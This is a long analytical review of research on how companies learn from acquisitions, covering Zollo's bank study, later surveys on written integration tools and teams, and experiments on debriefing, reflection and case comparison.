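The figures below are from the 2005 working paper. Zollo later revised the study more than once, including as *Superstitious learning in strategic events* (2007). The published article reports the main effects in the same directions. Todesco's Bocconi University article about the version accepted for publication, *And Now, Marchionne, Don't Yield to Superstition*, also puts the number of acquisitions at 167 and adds that the problem was worse at large companies.

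Zollo measured performance by the acquirer's abnormal return over 36 months. Respondents rated each past acquisition on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". A bank's *rated past success* was the share of its earlier acquisitions that received one of the top two ratings, and it averaged 48 per cent.

Managers' ratings had almost no relation to share returns. The correlation was 0.063, too small to distinguish from zero, and ratings accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in returns. When returns were compounded over the period instead of added up month by month, the correlation was −0.004.

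This may mean that managers were poor judges of their acquisitions, as Zollo suggests, but the two measures also cover different things. In the questionnaire, managers judged how well the systems conversion, the integration of staff and the integration as a whole had gone. A bank can merge a target smoothly after paying too much for it. Small targets also barely affect the acquirer's share price.

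Zollo then estimated a regression of this form:

abnormal return = a + b₁P + b₂E + b₃C + b₄H + b₅PE + b₆PC + b₇PH + controls

P is rated past success, E is the number of earlier acquisitions, C is the number of written tools and H is how much the earlier acquisitions differed. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average, so C = 0 means 4.8 tools and C = 1 means about 8.5. The products, such as PE, let the effect of one factor depend on another. The controls are the target's profitability, whether it was in the same area as the acquirer, the depth of integration and the sizes of the two banks.

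Without the products, a rise of one standard deviation in rated past success went with a return 21 points lower over the three years. Written tools went with a return 10 points higher, and experience made no significant difference. With the products included, the estimates were:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rated past success (P) | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Experience (E) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
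| Written tools (C) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Variety (H) | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| P × E | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| P × C | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| P × H | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The change in return that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in rated past success is therefore −0.14 − 0.18E + 0.19C + 0.14H. For banks with average variety, this gives:

| Experience | Written tools | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | −14 points |
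| One standard deviation above | Average | −32 points |
| Average | One standard deviation above | +5 points |
| One standard deviation above | One standard deviation above | −13 points |

Both predictions held. Zollo also concluded that the problem disappears at banks whose codification is at least one standard deviation above the mean, but on these coefficients that is true only of banks with average experience or less. A bank whose experience was also one standard deviation above the mean would need codification 1.7 standard deviations above the mean to cancel the effect, which is about eleven tools, or all of those on the list.

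The same coefficients imply that a similar rise in experience went with a return 11 points lower (0.07 − 0.18) at banks whose managers rated their past one standard deviation better than average, and 25 points higher (0.07 + 0.18) at banks whose managers rated it one standard deviation worse than average. The pattern may therefore come more from dissatisfied banks getting better than from satisfied banks getting worse, which would fit Hayward's finding that small losses helped.

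Written tools show the reverse pattern. They were associated with returns 21 points higher at banks that were pleased with their past acquisitions and 17 points lower at banks that were not. Zollo's theory explains the gain, because a written tool can make an overconfident manager stop and check, but it does not predict the loss. Some banks may have written manuals because their acquisitions were going badly, and continued to have trouble for the same reasons.

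### Why variety helped

Zollo measured variety by how profitable the earlier targets had been before the purchase. He thought this mattered because an acquirer usually replaces a weak bank's procedures with its own, but may want to keep or copy some of a strong bank's. Respondents rated each target on five steps, from bankrupt to outstanding, and he averaged the gap between ratings over every pair of earlier acquisitions:

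H = sum of the gaps between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a bank has bought five targets rated 1, 3, 3, 5 and 4, which makes ten pairs:

| Target | Gaps with the targets after it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First (1) | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 11 |
| Second (3) | 0, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Third (3) | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Fourth (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 18 |

The average gap is 18 ÷ 10, or 1.8. The survey average was 0.65, so this bank's experience is unusually varied. A bank that had bought only average performers would score zero.

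Among banks that rated their past acquisitions one standard deviation better than average, more variety was associated with a return 9 points higher (−0.05 + 0.14). Among banks with average ratings, it was associated with a return 5 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

This seems to conflict with Zollo and Winter's view that variety makes lessons harder to apply, but variety can also make managers more willing to check a lesson before applying it. A bank that has bought only healthy local rivals may never have seen its method fail. One that has also bought failing banks has more reason to ask which kind it is buying.

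Varied experience also gives managers more to compare. If a fast systems conversion went well at three healthy banks and badly at two failing ones, they have some idea of where it works, which they could not have learned from five healthy banks. Zollo expects the benefit to disappear or reverse when results are easy to interpret, because managers then need contrasting cases less and variety mostly makes it harder to identify the best solution.

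The 1998 finding that experience helped when past acquisitions were alike is harder to reconcile with this one. Similar acquisitions may make a bank's lessons more useful but its managers more complacent, so the net effect would depend on how good the managers think their record is. The two papers also used different samples, and one or both results could be due to chance.

The variety in this study was also narrow, because every target was a bank. The acquisitions may have fallen near the middle range of similarity that Hayward found most useful, and the result doesn't suggest that a bank would learn more by buying a hotel chain. The banks with the most varied acquisitions may have been those strong enough to buy failed institutions at government-run auctions during the savings-and-loan crisis, a wave of failures among American lenders. Their later returns could reflect that strength.

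### Other explanations for the results

Zollo accepts that regression to the mean could explain some of the negative link between the rated success of past acquisitions and the result of the next one, and he introduced the prediction about experience partly for that reason. He may have conceded too much, because if only luck were at work, banks with good records would do as well on average in their next acquisition as banks with bad records, not worse.

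He mentions another explanation that is harder to dismiss. Managers who think they have done badly may look for better methods and so do better on their next acquisition. He expected the prediction about experience to distinguish this explanation from overconfidence. But the gains from experience were largest at the dissatisfied banks, as one would expect if disappointment leads managers to learn and experience gives them more to learn from.

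Respondents rated all their acquisitions in 1996, so the ratings show what one manager thought then, not how confident the bank was before each deal. According to the dissertation, managers compared each acquisition with the bank's others. If the later ones had gone badly, the earlier ones may have looked better by comparison. This would produce a negative link between rated past success and later performance without any overconfidence at the time. For this effect to be strong, the ratings would have to follow returns fairly closely, which the correlation of 0.063 makes less likely. They might still do so within each bank, even if they do not across all the banks together.

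Zollo checked the ratings for 57 of the acquisitions by asking several people at the acquiring bank to fill in a second, more detailed questionnaire. The original overall rating of the integration had a correlation of 0.62 with a combined score from 24 questions about performance. This suggests that respondents had not answered carelessly, but the second questionnaire also relied on hindsight. Managers were generous in their ratings, which averaged 0.66 on a scale from −2 to 2 where zero meant average.

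*Few banks and overlapping returns.* The 167 acquisitions are not 167 independent pieces of evidence. If a bank makes two purchases six months apart, 30 of the 36 months in their returns are the same. Two purchases at random times in a ten-year period would share a little under 30 per cent of their months on average. With about 5.8 acquisitions per bank and a correlation of 0.3 between the results of the same bank, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of roughly

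√(1 + (5.8 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 1.56

A coefficient usually needs to be about twice its standard error to count as significant:

| Term | Coefficient ÷ standard error | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rated past success | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| P × experience | −4.5 | −2.9 |
| P × written tools | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| P × variety | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The correction is rough, and probably too large for factors that vary a lot across a bank's acquisitions. It still suggests that the link between experience and misplaced confidence is the most secure of these findings, and that the protective effects of written tools and variety are much less certain. Zollo got similar results with a 48-month window, but longer windows overlap even more.

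The survey covered one industry in one period. Zollo chose banking because many banks were buying others within a few years, which gave them the chance to learn and gave him enough acquisitions to study. But the industry was changing quickly. Between 1985 and 1995, the share of responding banks that integrated their targets minimally or not at all fell from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Banks were also accumulating written tools over these years, and the regression did not control for the year of the acquisition.

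Returns may also have changed over the same period for reasons unrelated to written tools. Zollo drew his benchmark companies from the whole stock market, not just from banking. If bank shares did better than other shares after the savings-and-loan crisis, later acquisitions would show higher abnormal returns, and written tools could appear to have caused them.

Another possible explanation is that investors, rather than the managers, were overconfident. A bank known for successful acquisitions may have an inflated share price when it announces the next one. Its return over the following three years would then be poor, even if its managers handled the merger as well as earlier ones. Comparing the bank with companies that have a similar market-to-book ratio removes some of this effect, but probably not all.

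Good management may explain why some banks both write manuals and make good acquisitions. Firm fixed effects would help by comparing each bank with itself, but Zollo left them out of his main results. He reports that adding separate constants for the most frequent acquirers made no substantial difference. He also argues that such constants could absorb part of the effects he wanted to measure, because experience, codification and rated past success are all characteristics of the bank.

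That argument is stronger for lasting differences between banks than for changes over time. The survey recorded the year in which a bank wrote each tool, so researchers could compare a bank's acquisitions before and after it wrote its integration manual. They would have to account for the year, because other things about the bank were changing too. With 29 banks, the result would probably be imprecise.

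The advantage of written tools also depends on the controls. The paper's simple correlations cover up to 530 acquisitions, and the one between the number of tools and abnormal returns is only 0.04. Banks with more tools tended to be larger and to buy more profitable targets, both of which were associated with lower returns in the regression. The advantage of tools appears once the regression controls for those differences. Controlling for size is reasonable, but controlling for the target's profitability is more questionable, because a due diligence manual may be the reason a bank chose a more profitable target. If the bank paid too much for that target as a result, the regression would not count the overpayment as an effect of the manual.

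## Later surveys and company cases: when written lessons help and when they are misapplied

Zollo's survey counted a bank's written tools but did not record what they contained. Later researchers have also mostly counted or rated tools, but some have asked whether acquirers with written tools keep repeating their last decision, and how free their staff are to depart from those tools.

### Repeating the last decision

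In Colorado, Banc One applied its usual systems conversion to a subsidiary that was already partway through one of its own. The staff could have learned of the danger from earlier conversions only if a company acquired earlier had also been changing systems when Banc One converted it.

*Learning or Inertia?* (2017), by Castellaneta, Valentini and Zollo, examines the same kind of habit in how a sample of American banks decided whether to integrate the banks they acquired. Banks with more integration experience tended to repeat their previous decision, and this persistence was associated with poor results.

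Experience made banks more likely to repeat their last decision, and written tools changed the size of that effect. It was stronger at banks with a few written tools than at banks with none, and it weakened only at banks with many. With invented figures, five extra mergers might raise the chance of repeating the last decision by 10 percentage points at a bank with no written tools, 15 points at a bank with two and 3 points at a bank with ten.

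A little writing could be worse than none if the tools a bank writes first involve the least thought. Checklists and spreadsheets were the most common tools in Zollo's survey, so a bank with low codification probably had little else. These would give staff a fixed procedure without explaining why they should integrate one target and leave another alone. FM magazine's *How to successfully integrate mergers and acquisitions* similarly criticizes most company playbooks as collections of templates from previous deals, often out of sequence and confusing to anyone planning the next integration. This is a practitioner's opinion, but such a playbook would make it easy to repeat the approach used in the last deal.

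Flexibility could also lead to heavy codification, rather than result from it, because a bank that changes its approach from one merger to the next has to write new instructions and so ends up with more tools. Repetition is not always a mistake, since a bank that keeps buying similar branch networks has good reason to treat them alike. The poor results suggest that banks repeated themselves too often on average, but do not show which mergers they should have handled differently. The sample may also overlap with that of Zollo's earlier survey, so the two studies may not be independent evidence that extensive codification protects experienced banks.

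A manual also covers only the kinds of purchase someone chose to write about. *Contextualizing Deliberate Learning from Acquisitions* reports a survey of 115 manufacturers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Market-oriented firms, which watch their customers and competitors closely, wrote down more than others and concentrated on acquisitions within their own market. Entrepreneurial firms, which are more willing to take risks on new ventures, concentrated on acquisitions outside it. A market-oriented firm could therefore have a long manual with almost nothing about unfamiliar purchases, where its staff most need help.

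### Who checks whether the manual fits

Heimeriks, Schijven and Gates (2012), in *Manifestations of higher-order routines*, argued that writing down experience makes it harder for a company to adapt its routines to each acquisition. They based the argument partly on in-depth qualitative research and tested it with a survey of 85 active acquirers. They proposed that successful acquirers also develop "higher-order routines", practices that keep staff from applying a written routine to a deal it does not suit.

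For example, a manual might tell staff to merge the two sales forces within 100 days. A higher-order routine might be a meeting before every integration, where people who worked on earlier deals go through the manual and strike out the steps that don't suit the new target. The remaining steps will vary from deal to deal.

If Heimeriks and colleagues are right, two companies with identical manuals could get opposite results because only one holds such a meeting. A survey that counts manuals would put both companies in the same group and show little or no effect. However, Heimeriks and colleagues studied active acquirers, and a company that buys once every five years may have nobody from an earlier deal to invite.

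Some companies give this work to a dedicated acquisitions team. *How to Improve Acquisition Performance* (Trichterborn, zu Knyphausen-Aufseß and Schweizer, 2016) surveyed 205 German companies that had bought at least one other German company between 2003 and 2006, excluding banks, insurers and property companies. Of these, 124 had a dedicated team.

Drawing on earlier research and interviews with practitioners, they say such a team should keep a database of past acquisitions and a list of the people who worked on them, turn this material into a standard process with checklists and templates, hold meetings to spread the knowledge, and apply it to the next deal. The company should also set up a central steering committee that managers can call on when existing knowledge is not enough.

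Trichterborn and colleagues scored each company's learning process on how far its managers discussed acquisitions, wrote lessons down, shared them and trained others in them. Managers rated performance themselves. They compared their original expectations with the actual sales, market share, margins and gains from combining the businesses, and said whether they would make the same acquisition again.

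A team with one standard deviation more influence went with a learning score 0.273 standard deviations higher. A learning score one standard deviation higher went in turn with rated performance 0.343 standard deviations higher. The team's effect by way of learning is the product of the two:

0.273 × 0.343 ≈ 0.09

Trichterborn and colleagues concluded that a team improves performance only through the learning process, because the remaining direct link was not statistically significant. But their estimate of the direct link was 0.09, the same as for the indirect link, though less certain. The survey therefore does not show that a team without a learning process achieves nothing. It is also weak evidence on the value of having a team at all, because the researchers scored how much influence the team had, and companies without one had nothing to score.

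Bauer, King and colleagues (2024), in *Acquisition integration capabilities and organizational design*, found almost the reverse in 311 responses from German-speaking countries, the Nordic countries and China. Having an acquisitions department was directly associated with higher performance ratings (0.13) but had no clear link to "integration capability", meaning the ability to carry out an integration quickly and change the plan in a controlled way when circumstances change.

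The two surveys are easier to reconcile if central teams help most by finding and assessing targets. This may be so because business units normally supply the people for integration, as Trichterborn and colleagues point out. *Does the team and its structure influence success in company acquisitions?*, a study from the German business school WHU, looked at returns instead of ratings. Using responses from 65 firms, it linked differences in the practices of internal teams to acquisition returns. Internal teams created value at the start of a deal and again after the merger, but the study found no evidence that using outside advisers went with better returns. That fits the idea that a company gains by doing the thinking itself, though it may also be that companies call in advisers for their most difficult deals.

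### Writing, routine and conversation

A company can keep what it learned in documents or in the habits of its staff. *Benefitting from Acquisition Experience During Integration* (Felker, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately in a survey of 113 manufacturers in German-speaking countries. The survey measured codified experience by how far the company had written guidance on its acquisition process, and routine by how far staff handled integration in the same way and order each time. Managers again rated performance themselves, this time against their main competitors.

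Felker and colleagues also asked how far each company used a standard approach to integrating strategy, marketing, research and operations. Both writing and routine were associated with more standardisation, and companies that standardised more had better ratings. The coefficient linking standardisation to ratings was 0.42, but it falls to about 0.28 when the model also includes direct effects of writing and routine on performance.

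Whether companies drew their standard approach from documents or from habit depended on how much they relied on acquisitions for growth, which the researchers call strategic intent. Adding and subtracting their coefficients gives roughly the following, in standard deviations of standardisation:

| Reliance on acquisitions | Effect of more writing | Effect of more routine |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.17 | 0.50 |
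| Average | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.71 | −0.06 |

Their explanation is that top managers with a clear acquisition strategy can use documents to direct staff more easily than they can use habits, because habits are harder to see and monitor. A company with such a strategy may also be the most likely to apply its manual to a target that doesn't fit, because its managers have the strongest reason to want every integration done the same way.

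The good ratings for standard integration and Heimeriks and colleagues' warning could both hold, though they seem to conflict, if most of these manufacturers bought targets that resembled one another. The manufacturers had made three or four acquisitions in five years on average, and Felker and colleagues did not report how much the targets differed. The routine score partly measures similarity, since it includes a question about whether integration tasks were alike across acquisitions. Zollo and Winter would also expect habit to work fairly well when tasks are alike. About 13 of the companies reported no previous acquisition in the period, so it is hard to know what their answers about routine described.

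Bauer and colleagues compared written knowledge with tacit, or unwritten, knowledge. To measure tacit knowledge, they asked how easily staff could get help from experienced colleagues and whether staff learned through informal discussion and mentoring. A score one standard deviation higher on this measure was associated with rated performance 0.33 standard deviations higher. The figure for written knowledge was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

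Written knowledge was much more strongly linked to integration capability in decentralised companies than in centralised ones. The coefficient was about 0.28 in a company one standard deviation more "decentralised" than average, and about 0.01 in one equally far towards the centralised end. For unwritten knowledge the pattern was reversed, with coefficients of 0.20 and 0.45. (The article's abstract states the result for written knowledge the other way round.) Bauer and colleagues reason that in a centralised company the same few people handle every integration and learn by repetition, while a decentralised one often has to give the job to managers who have never done it and need a manual.

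However, "decentralised" only loosely describes what the researchers measured. The most heavily weighted part of the score rests on four questions, and only one is about whether decisions are decentralised. The others are about whether the company is open to change, encourages people to question the status quo and has an open climate for communication. Written lessons may therefore help most where staff feel free to disagree with them, because staff who can't object may follow a lesson even when it doesn't fit. One manager told the researchers, "We have all these checklists, but sometimes they just do not fit".

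The simple correlations with rated performance are strikingly similar in the three surveys:

| Survey | Written lessons | Unwritten learning | Amount of acquisition experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trichterborn and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.35 (discussion) | 0.23 |
| Felker and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.37 (routine) | 0.15 |
| Bauer and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.40 (help from colleagues) | 0.00 |

Writing lessons down did better than the amount of experience in every comparison, as Zollo and Winter's theory predicts. It did slightly worse than the unwritten kinds of learning, although each of the three gaps, taken alone, could be due to chance. On this evidence, a company that talks through its acquisitions does about as well as one that writes manuals. But many companies do both, and the correlation between discussion and writing in Trichterborn and colleagues' survey was 0.67, so the survey can hardly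 separate their effects.

### What managers' ratings can show

In each of these surveys, one manager usually answered the questions about both the company's learning and its performance. A manager who thinks well of the company may overstate both. If such optimism accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in each answer, it would produce a correlation of 0.30 between them even if learning had no effect on performance.

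Respondents' optimism could even produce the order of the columns in the table. The number of past acquisitions is a fact, so respondents have little room to give a flattering answer. They have more room when judging whether the company has useful documents, and the most when judging whether colleagues are easy to learn from.

Each team checked for this by testing whether a single factor dominated all the answers. None did, but a moderate bias would pass that test. Trichterborn and colleagues also got ratings from 22 additional respondents. Their index of agreement ran from 0.26 to 0.46 depending on the question, so more than half of the variation in a single rating came from who was answering and other noise.

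Comparisons with outside data were more encouraging. For 58 of Bauer and colleagues' firms, ratings correlated at 0.41 to 0.51 with financial records. Felker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between one of their ratings and company growth, in a subsample of about 15. These correlations are far above the 0.06 that Zollo found between bank managers' ratings and share returns. But a company that was growing anyway would score well on both the ratings and the records, whatever the acquisition contributed. Zollo and Singh's bank study took performance from the accounts, and it remains stronger evidence for written tools than any of these three surveys.

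### Hewlett-Packard and Corning

Companies with good reputations have also chosen opposite methods for their alliances. Hewlett-Packard relied on post-mortems and a thick binder, and Corning on apprenticeship. Bauer and colleagues' results suggest how both could work. Hewlett-Packard opened its alliance workshops to any manager, which makes sense if someone with no experience might have to run an alliance and could start from the binder. An apprentice at Corning worked with an experienced colleague who could tell them when the usual approach would not suit a particular partner. A binder can do that only if its writers foresaw the case. However, the apprentice had no record against which to check the colleague's beliefs, and could learn a superstition as easily as a sound rule.

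These two companies are weak evidence about either method. Researchers noticed both because of their reputations, so they would not have picked a company with a 400-page binder and a string of failed alliances. Partners in an alliance also remain separate companies, so their managers avoid most of the integration work that an acquisition requires. Corning shows that a company can earn a strong reputation for handling rare deals without a manual, and it probably helped that experienced people stayed long enough to teach others.

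Hewlett-Packard's binder condensed many alliances into advice and inevitably lost some of the detail that made each case different, but the post-mortems kept it. A manager who doubted a piece of advice could read the post-mortems of the alliances behind it, provided the binder named them.

### What a written lesson needs

A usable lesson has to let readers find out whether it applies to them. For a bank's rule about converting systems within six months, a full entry, with invented details, might look like this:

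| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Convert the target's systems within six months. |
| Conditions | The target is a branch bank with fewer than 100 branches and no systems change of its own under way. |
| Evidence | Five conversions. Four finished on time with few complaints. One overran by five months after the target's systems staff left. We have not tried a slower conversion. |
| Owner | The head of systems integration, who revises this entry after every acquisition. |
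| Departure | If any condition fails, the integration manager proposes another plan to the steering committee, and records the reason and the result. |

None of the surveys compared manuals with and without these parts. The case for each part is based on how written lessons have gone wrong or plausibly could.

*Conditions* would have mattered most in Colorado. Banc One's case suggests the third condition in the table, which a member of staff could have checked with one telephone call. But people usually discover that a lesson depends on a condition only after applying the lesson where the condition doesn't hold. Before Colorado, a careful writer at Banc One might have listed the target's size and type of business without thinking to mention a conversion already under way. Writers can partly make up for this by describing past cases in enough detail for readers to notice differences the writers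 missed.

Readers need the *evidence* to judge how far to rely on the lesson. Four successes in five conversions is a weak basis for a rule. Noting that nobody has tried a slower conversion is as useful as giving the count, because it shows that the bank has no comparison. The entry should also say how success was measured. Staff can observe soon after a merger whether a conversion "finished on time with few complaints", whereas "the merger was a success" may be only one manager's opinion.

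An *owner* has to keep the entry up to date, because a manual that nobody revises will eventually describe kinds of targets the company no longer buys. An acquisitions team like the one Trichterborn and colleagues describe could be the owner, but a company that rarely buys cannot justify a permanent team. It could instead give each entry to a manager whose regular job is close to its subject, such as the head of systems, a post that will probably still exist in ten years.

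The *rule for departing* from the lesson addresses the inertia that Castellaneta, Heimeriks and their colleagues describe. Without one, an integration manager who sees that the manual doesn't fit must either follow it or quietly break it, and the company learns nothing from the result of a quiet break. Asking for a written reason takes an hour or two and leaves a record of how the alternative turned out.

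Such records can mislead because managers will mostly depart from the manual when a target is difficult. Departures may therefore turn out worse than ordinary integrations even if every one was the right decision. Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary integrations succeed, and difficult ones succeed 30 per cent of the time by the manual and 50 per cent with a tailored plan. The records will show 80 per cent success for following the manual and 50 per cent for departing from it, and a hasty reader would conclude that managers should stop departing. The owner of the entry would have to compare each departure with other difficult targets, and a company that has made five or ten acquisitions may have only one or two of those.

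## Experiments on reviewing events and comparing cases

Companies choose whether to write down what they learn, so surveys of acquirers can't easily show whether writing caused better results. Experimenters can assign people and small teams to different ways of learning, but only on tasks much shorter than a merger.

### Asking why something went well

A debriefing, also known as an after-action or after-event review, is a structured discussion of one recent event. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, compared two kinds of debriefing in an elite unit of the Israeli army. Soldiers on a navigation course memorised a route, then walked it alone for several hours without using a map, trying to reach about five points quickly. After each exercise, a commander debriefed each soldier for about 15 minutes. In one company, the commanders asked only about failures, as they always had.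 In the other, they also asked which decisions had led to successes.

The study covered 98 soldiers, of whom 76 had usable scores. Average scores over three successive exercises were:

| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |
| Gain | 16.9 | 30.0 |

The company that also reviewed successes gained 13 points more, or about half a standard deviation. Eight of those points only made up for its lower starting score. Its final lead of five points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and with 76 soldiers a difference that small could easily be chance. Ellis and Davidi report a p-value of .05 for the difference in improvement, but their test statistic corresponds to about .055, which just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

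The army did not let the researchers assign soldiers individually or leave a group without debriefings. It had originally placed soldiers in the two companies at random, but the companies did this part of the course a week apart and under different commanders, so a better commander or easier weather could account for some of the difference. Since every soldier had some kind of debriefing, the study also can't show whether debriefing is better than no debriefing.

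Interviews with ten soldiers from each company gave a clearer result. At the start, soldiers named about seven causes and outcomes when explaining a failure but only four when explaining a success. After a week, the number for successes had risen from 4.2 to 7.3 in the company using the new debriefings, but only from 3.8 to 4.0 in the other company. When the other company later switched to the new method, its number rose to 7.1.

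An acquirer that reviews only its bad purchases may similarly have little idea why its good ones worked. But Ellis and Davidi counted the soldiers' explanations without checking whether they were right. A soldier with a wrong explanation may find out on the next day's route, while managers could list several wrong reasons for a successful merger and become more confident as a result.

### The average effect of a debriefing

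*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples covering 2,136 people or teams. On average, debriefing was associated with performance 0.67 standard deviations higher, or 0.54 when three extreme results were excluded. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe 0.67 as an improvement of about 25 per cent. This matches a rise of 25 percentile points, from the middle of the comparison group to about the 75th percentile, rather than performing a task 25 per cent better.

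In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people with their own earlier performance, so practice could have produced some of the gain. The other 17 had a comparison group without debriefings, and their average effect was similar (0.72, compared with 0.63 in the 29). This counts against practice as the main explanation. However, researchers had often not assigned people at random, so the teams that received debriefings may have been better to begin with.

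Studies that used subjective ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for studies that used objective measures. The acquirer surveys that relied on managers' ratings may also have exaggerated the benefits of learning.

A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a larger average effect, 0.79, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). It is only partly a replication of the earlier analysis, because the two reviewed much the same field. In a summary of both, the Australian Catholic University (ACU) gave the evidence in the earlier one a modest quality rating, because it mixed randomised with non-randomised studies and their results varied widely.

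Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only debriefings in which participants took an active part and had more than one source of information, such as teammates, an observer or a video, so they left out private diaries. Their average therefore combines the benefits of talking and of hearing what someone else saw.

Debriefings with an impartial facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, three times the figure for those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013), in *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*, tested a similar question with 40 operating-room teams in simulated crises. Teams improved whether they ran the debriefing themselves or an instructor did, with no significant difference between the two. But if the teams were split evenly, the difference would have had to be very large, about 0.9 standard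 deviations, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### Fifteen minutes of writing

*Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014) studied written reflection. The 2023 version of the working paper reports ten experiments with 4,340 participants. Lafayette College's *Improve Your Learning* describes two experiments from an earlier version.

In one experiment, adults recruited online searched grids of numbers for two that added up to ten. After a practice round, the researchers randomly assigned them to spend three minutes writing about their strategies, doing more puzzles or watching a cooking video. Those who wrote then solved more puzzles than either of the other groups. The extra practice made no detectable difference compared with the video, so doing better than practice was a low standard. It may still be a fair comparison for acquisitions, since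 the pooled deal records suggest that companies also learn very little from one more purchase.

The field experiment took place at Wipro BPO, an Indian company that handles customer support for other businesses. New employees joined in groups of 10 to 25, and each whole group received one of three treatments for the last 15 minutes of the working day:

- The first wrote about at least two lessons from the day's training.
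- The second wrote for ten minutes, then explained the lessons to another trainee for five.
- The third carried on with the training.

At the end of training, everyone took the company's test. According to Business Insider's *This Simple Daily Exercise Boosts Employee Performance*, those who wrote scored 23 per cent higher than those who did neither, and those who wrote and explained scored 25 per cent higher. The researchers judged the difference between the first group and the second negligible.

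This is one of the few designs that partly separates writing from talking. Participants who spent five minutes explaining the lessons instead of writing did about as well as those who only wrote. No group talked without writing first, so we can't tell whether discussion alone would have been enough. No group received lessons written by someone else either, which would have tested Zollo and Winter's claim that the writer learns more than the reader. Ellis and Davidi cite Webb's review of 19 studies, in which giving detailed explanations correlated more strongly with achievement than receiving them. That fits the claim, although students who already understand a subject are also the most able to explain it.

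Assigning whole groups makes the result less certain than assigning the same number of trainees individually would. A better trainer, for example, would raise all the scores in a group. If the scores of trainees in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, a group of 17 provides about as much information as 6.5 independent trainees (17 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.1)).

Another reason for doubt is that Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *Learning by Thinking*, in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). *Learning by Thinking* was not among the four papers that the blog Data Colada questioned in its 2023 series. Even so, its results would be much easier to rely on if an independent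 team replicated them.

Across the ten experiments, Di Stefano and colleagues found that reflection helped most early in the learning curve, provided people already had enough experience to reflect on. They also found signs that it could help with different but related tasks. Both findings are encouraging for a company with few and varied acquisitions. But a company that has made two acquisitions has had far less practice than someone who has done a dozen puzzles, and may not yet have enough experience for reflection to help.

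In another puzzle experiment, described by Education Week (2014), reflection also increased participants' reported confidence in their ability to solve difficult problems. The researchers thought this confidence helped to explain their better performance. The added confidence is harmless when people will soon discover a bad strategy in the next round of puzzles, but it could worsen Zollo's confidence trap when results are ambiguous.

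### Two stories are better than one

Debriefing and reflection usually concern one event or one kind of task. Research on analogy is about how people apply a lesson from one situation to another that looks quite different, which is closer to what an acquirer has to do.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten finds it without help. Before trying the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down any one road, because the roads are mined. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and meet at the fortress. Most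 of these participants did not think to use the story until the experimenter suggested it.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to get people to draw a general lesson from one such story by asking them to summarise it, adding a statement of the principle, or adding a diagram. None of these helped much. They then gave people two stories with the same solution, for example the general's and one about putting out a fire with many small hoses, and asked them to describe how the stories were alike. Roughly twice as many solved the tumour problem without a hint as in a group that compared the general's story with an irrelevant one. About nine in ten of those who described the shared principle well solved the problem, against about three in ten of those who described it poorly. The statements and diagrams did help when people had two stories.

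Both groups in that comparison wrote about similarities, so writing alone can't explain the difference. The result casts doubt on the usual post-mortem, which summarises one project and ends by stating the lesson. Gick and Holyoak's readers did something similar with a single story, and it seldom led them to use the lesson on a different problem.

Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner studied the idea in business schools. Much of their research concerned contingent contracts, in which payment depends on a future event that the two sides disagree about. Acquirers use a version called an earn-out. If the seller expects the target's sales to double and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a lower price now and a further payment if sales double.

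*Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999) found that management students were more likely to use a principle in a new negotiation if they had compared two cases than if they had read the same cases separately. In a later study by the same researchers, *Avoiding Missed Opportunities in Managerial Life* (2000), one group wrote advice for the main character in each of two cases, while the other compared the cases and stated the principle they shared. The students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in a face-to-face negotiation. Within that group, those who stated the principle better were more likely to use it, whereas the quality of the other group's advice did not predict whether they would.

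Everyone in this experiment read two cases and wrote about them, so it isolates the effect of comparing cases better than any of the debriefing studies isolate the effect of talking. A company could therefore write a thoughtful report on each acquisition and still fail to use the lessons if nobody compared the reports.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled 57 experiments and found that comparing cases improved learning by an average of 0.50 standard deviations over other methods, such as studying cases one at a time. The effect was larger when learners were tested immediately afterwards.

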